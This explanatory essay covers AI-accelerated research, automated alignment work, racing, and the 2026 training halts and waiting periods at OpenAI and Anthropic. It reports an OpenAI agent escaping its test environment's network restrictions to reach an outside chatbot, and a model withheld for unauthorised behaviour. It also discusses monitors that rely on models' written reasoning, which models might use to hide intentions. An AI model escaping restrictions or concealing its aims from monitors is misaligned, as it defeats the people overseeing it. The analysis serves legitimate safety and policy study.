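A small experiment supports the idea that newer models speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well because the result is easy to measure by timing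 the script.

The acceleration surprised researchers who track it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial effect, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A plan to stop at a threshold doesn't work if developers find out months later that they have passed it.

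### Letting AI do the safety research

Many developers hope to use AI to help safety research keep pace with capabilities. They would make one generation of AI trustworthy enough to work on alignment, run many copies of it, and use the results to align a more capable generation, which would then do the same for the next. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people supervise stronger systems.

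The plan to use AI for safety research has had some success with small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models much worse at other things. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best methods reduced the failures significantly. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method in a single attempt, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

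Eight hours is very little time for a research idea, so this doesn't show that AI is better than people at alignment research in general. The choice of problems also gave the agents a large advantage, because public benchmarks already measured all ten failures. Somebody had to notice each failure and build a test for it before the agents could improve the score.

AI models are still bad at that earlier step. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

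Developers find it harder to train models for work where nobody can quickly or clearly tell whether it succeeded, as Newsroom America also reports. Deciding what to research next is one example. AI may therefore stay most useful for research whose results are easy to check, which includes a lot of capability research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how the plan to have AIs do alignment research could fail even if the AIs don't sabotage it. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so a systematic error could get past both the AIs and the people checking their work. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who knew they had none would at least have a reason to stop.

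### Does AI help safety more than capabilities?

AI assistance helps safety research catch up only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities. Suppose AI does checkable work ten times as fast as people but can't speed up anything else. If a share f of a field's work is checkable, the field as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/10).

If 80% of capability research is checkable, AI makes it go about 3.6 times as fast. If only 40% of safety research is checkable, AI makes it go about 1.6 times as fast, and the 24-month safety project takes about 15 months. In those 15 months, capability researchers do work that would have taken them 55 months without AI, so the safety project is further behind capabilities when it finishes than if nobody had used AI.

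The shares are invented, and companies could influence the outcome by assigning more of their AI agents to safety. Safety researchers could also turn more of their problems into ones with a measurable answer. But even infinitely fast AI would make safety research only 1.7 times as fast in this example, because people would still have to do 60% of the work at their own speed. If AI has already doubled the pace of capabilities at Anthropic, as METR estimates, safety research has to go twice as fast to keep up.

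### Safety that depends on weak models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It acknowledges that this argument could fail in several ways. For example, capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

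Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

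The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as an employee and should be able to judge more for themselves.

If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each increase in capability makes them less safe unless safeguards or alignment methods improve at the same time. The review gives little reason to think they are improving fast enough. Lifland wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but given the current science of risk assessment, he expects contested judgement calls about which ones to block.

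### What racing does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when companies race, less safety work gets done before AI reaches any given level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI agents from safety to capability work.

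They add that a lot of safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities, is useful only to developers who can stop. The same is true of AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work safely from a model that may be misaligned. Most researchers accept that these methods work only up to some level of capability, so a developer that relies on them must eventually hold back or find something better.

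Supporters of racing can reply that slowing down AI would also slow down safety research, because that research depends on progress at the frontier. Stronger models are better research subjects, since results from weak ones may not carry over, and they can also do some of the research. Amodei also values strong models as research subjects, but he treats this as a reason to slow down now.

Stronger models can speed up safety research, but a race to build them can still reduce how much gets done before a given generation arrives. In an example with made-up numbers, researchers make 1 unit of safety progress a month with the first generation of models, 2 with the second and 4 with the third. If each generation lasts six months, they have made 42 units of progress by the time the fourth arrives. If a race shortens each generation to three months, they have made only 21.

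The reply does affect when to slow down. Six extra months with the first generation would add 6 units, while six with the third would add 24. Waiting until the third generation to slow down is therefore more productive, but also more dangerous, because researchers would spend those months with more capable models.

Racing could still help safety if it brought in enough money or talent to more than make up for the lost time. A company with the best models earns more and can hire more safety researchers. In the example, though, the researchers would have to work more than twice as fast at every stage, and safety teams seem to get only a small share of their companies' compute.

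Stronger models also help less with the parts of safety that aren't technical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws and adapting institutions take time, especially in democracies, and that progress in machine learning won't by itself produce a political agreement between the United States and China. Even if technical research kept pace, AGI could arrive before governments were ready to prevent its misuse or a war over it.

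### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, while Lifland and his colleagues want many years. The estimates differ partly because Amodei's is the time needed to greatly reduce the risk, and theirs is the time needed to make it very small. The table is based on the assumptions that the risk starts at 20% and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year.

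| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after two years | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

If research removes 50% of the remaining risk each year, both could be right. Two years would cut the risk by three quarters, which is a great reduction, but getting it down to one in a thousand would take nearly eight years. However, Amodei also aims for very small risks, so if he expects a year or two to be enough, he must think research can remove nearly all of the remaining risk each year.

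Progress on failures that researchers can already measure may well be that fast, since AI agents can do much of the work. But METR's review, and the failure of AI models to design useful evaluations, suggest much slower progress in detecting misalignment that nobody has measured. Such misalignment probably accounts for most of the danger from AGI, so Lifland's estimate is more plausible than Amodei's, although it is unclear how many years "many" is.

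The risk may not fall smoothly. If alignment requires a new theory, as Soares suspects, the risk could stay near 20% for ten years and then drop sharply in the eleventh. A two-year pause would then reduce the risk very little unless researchers were already close to the theory.

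## Pauses that developers have made, and how much time they gained

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Wozniak and Musk.

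No major developer stopped. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and announced the finished model in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and the much stronger Claude 3 the following March. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company, xAI, in July and had a chatbot ready by November. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but that it was building on GPT-4 in ways that also raised safety questions.

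None of these companies released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months were over. The rivals needed longer than that to catch up, but to someone who looked only at public models, the delay could have looked like compliance. The proposed limit was also odd, because OpenAI was the only company known to have reached it. Everyone else could have kept training up to GPT-4's level during the pause.

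### The halts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks instead of six months. It halted work again in September, and Anthropic announced its own measures in November.

| Measure | What prompted it | What stopped | What carried on | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer halt | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned training run | Security work and testing | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | About 20% more compute for monitored work |
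| OpenAI's September halt | An agent got round a network restriction | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | ChatGPT and sales to software developers | 20 September to 1 October | One abandoned training run |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Its release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | A missed release |
| Anthropic's training delay | No particular incident | Pre-training of its next model | Other research, and sales | At least six weeks, until January | No figure published |
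| Anthropic's waiting period | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | All other uses of the model | 14 days per model | No figure published |

OpenAI announced the summer halt on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of the halt to July.

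The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest frontier run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure machines. The company moved its safety and alignment work first.

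On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra and was slowing it down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 11 September, five weeks later, the model was on sale. People were using it so heavily that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The same week, Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival companies.

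The monitoring that OpenAI added may slow its work more than the halt did. The work it covers takes about 20% more compute, so the same chips can do about 17% less of it. Over a year, that is a loss of almost nine weeks, compared with two weeks for the halt. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because the monitoring covers only the riskiest work and OpenAI can buy more chips.

The monitoring also came with a rule for when to pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test. One weakness is that the system partly relies on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do. OpenAI says it designed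 its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round the network restrictions in its test environment and reached a public chatbot outside. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was well within the limit OpenAI had set in August, so the company seems to have used the first halt well. But the alarm went off only after the agent had got out, which it did even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

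OpenAI responded by halting training, evaluation and tool use for its newest generation of models. It later said the halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running. OpenAI blocked the escape route in two places, abandoned the training run involved, and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. It told Condon that it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

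Together, the two halts lasted about 25 days. Even if OpenAI and all its rivals had stopped all work, the halts would have gained less than a month. At METR's measured rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 17% in 25 days. Each halt gave OpenAI's engineers enough time to repair the environments in which it trains and tests its models, but didn't give researchers enough time to work out how to train a model that wouldn't try to escape.

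### A model that missed the bar

On 28 September, with the second halt still in force, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

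Customers pay for an agent in large part for its persistence, so when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, it gave up a model that was in some ways better than the one it was selling. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a halt after an embarrassing accident, because OpenAI acted on the model's behaviour before the public had used it. But OpenAI held back only the release, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers had to wait several weeks for an improved Astra, and OpenAI's work on GPT-6.1 may well have helped to produce GPT-6.2.

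### Calls to slow down and a faster year

In August, shortly after OpenAI described its first halt, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Less than four weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the essay, he committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators, a step that didn't depend on anyone else. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

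Evaluators can confirm that a company has slowed down, but they don't make it slow down. The plan's limits on speed came in its second and third steps, which required other companies and then other governments to agree. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would delay anything by a given time.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day, though Hassabis said the details needed work. None of the three said how long a delay should last. Berkowitz suggested waiting to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through.

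On 5 November the Associated Press reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had studied the company's internal data for about eleven weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They also found that the public version of the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

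METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving using AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

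This is weak evidence that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and rapid progress was his main reason for writing it. The result is more useful for estimating how large a slowdown would have to be. If Anthropic now moves 1.9 times as fast as it used to, it would have to stop completely for 47% of the time, or about 25 weeks a year, to return to its old average pace. Across the confidence interval, that share ranges from a third to nearly two thirds.

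Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report and about eight weeks after the essay. The release didn't break any commitment, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial", given how short leads are. Ortutay reports that the delay will continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

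Anthropic's delay is the first in this record that wasn't prompted by an accident, and the first to come with a promise to extend it if the safety work isn't finished. That promise resembles what advocates of a pause want, except that Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. The timing was also convenient for the company, which had a new flagship model to sell while it waited.

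The company's other measure is the 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. As worded, the rule lets staff use the new model for safety research immediately and continue capability research with the previous model.

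Eadicicco (2026) reports in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had taken a third measure, pausing the general release of new advanced models. Lotz and Ortutay describe a delay to training but don't mention a pause in releases.

OpenAI published its own essay later that day, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future". They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, and limits that would change over time on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Those limits would take effect later than Anthropic's measures, perhaps after AGI, and would require a way to measure intelligence above the human level, which nobody has yet. Lotz reports no new delay to OpenAI's training.

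### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far Anthropic's measures would delay its two milestones, the full automation of AI research and then of nearly all white-collar work. The group runs a computer model in which AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and calculates how much later each milestone arrives when companies follow a given rule. All its figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

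By these estimates, the six-week training delay gains only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of its length, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep improving existing models and methods, and the new run can use what they learn in the meantime. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work. If each delay gained two and a half days, the company would need about 146 of them to gain one year.

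The 14-day wait gains more time because it applies to every new frontier model instead of just one. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the group expects the first milestone to arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants from all companies, the estimated delays are about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second. Lifland generously assumes that this longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could use smaller upgrades immediately.

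The Swedish mathematician Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, with no progress during each 14-day wait. That gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, about three times the AI Futures Project's estimate for the second milestone.

Much of the difference comes from what researchers do while they wait. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one. If researchers have to use the old model for w more days, they lose only

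w × (1 − 1/s)

days of work with the new one. The table multiplies this by six generations, on the assumption that each generation lasts longer than the wait.

| How much each new model speeds up research | Time gained with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |
| 1.5× | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 2× | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
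| Research stops without the new model | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

This calculation is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's, but its row for 1.5× comes close to their figures for the second milestone. It shows why a waiting period gains more time as AI becomes more important to research. In 2023, when models contributed little, a wait would have gained almost nothing. By this calculation, even a 90-day wait gains less than a year unless each model makes research about three times as fast as the last.

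These figures apply when the company that waits would otherwise have reached the milestones first. If Anthropic waits 14 days and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI may build the first AI that automates research, possibly by the original date. Anthropic's wait could still slow its rivals a little, since companies learn from one another's models.

### How people judge the record

Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards the law he wants, and the company hopes to formalise them over time. Lifland would prefer a full pause, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising pauses. A company that has tried a waiting period will know which teams it disrupts and how outsiders could check it. OpenAI's second halt supports this view, since the company improved its monitoring in the summer and then was quick to detect the September incident.

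Häggström thinks the steps are absurdly small. After the September essay, he compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. After the November essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He wants the driver to stop. He also objects that Amodei favours a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

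His estimate of 84 days was probably too generous to Anthropic, which makes his complaint stronger. His demand is harder to assess, because a company that waits alone may lose its lead without delaying the first dangerous AI by much. But that is a weaker excuse for refusing to wait 60 days than for refusing to wait several years, especially for a company that has just put off a training run by six weeks.

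The same disagreement appears in a debate about whether the companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies supporting it, and Häggström agrees with them.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. His larger complaint is that the company races towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate". He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

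Opponents of slowing AI development think the same measures would help China. On the day Amodei's essay came out in September, Sacks promoted the argument that adversaries without qualms about AI development would catch up. Later that month, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". According to Condon, he told reporters that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

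The objection about losing ground to China doesn't fit what the companies have done so far. If the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it shortens the US lead in those capabilities by the same amount. Even a four-week delay from the 14-day rule would use up no more than about a sixth of a six-month lead. Amodei can call the delay substantial because he is counting the time until Anthropic's next large model, which matters to customers. Lifland is counting the time until AI can do certain kinds of work, and by that measure both the gain in safety and the loss to China are tiny.

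The opponents would have a better case against a 60-to-90-day wait that applied only to American companies. It might delay those companies by three and a half to five months, enough to lose most of a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down.
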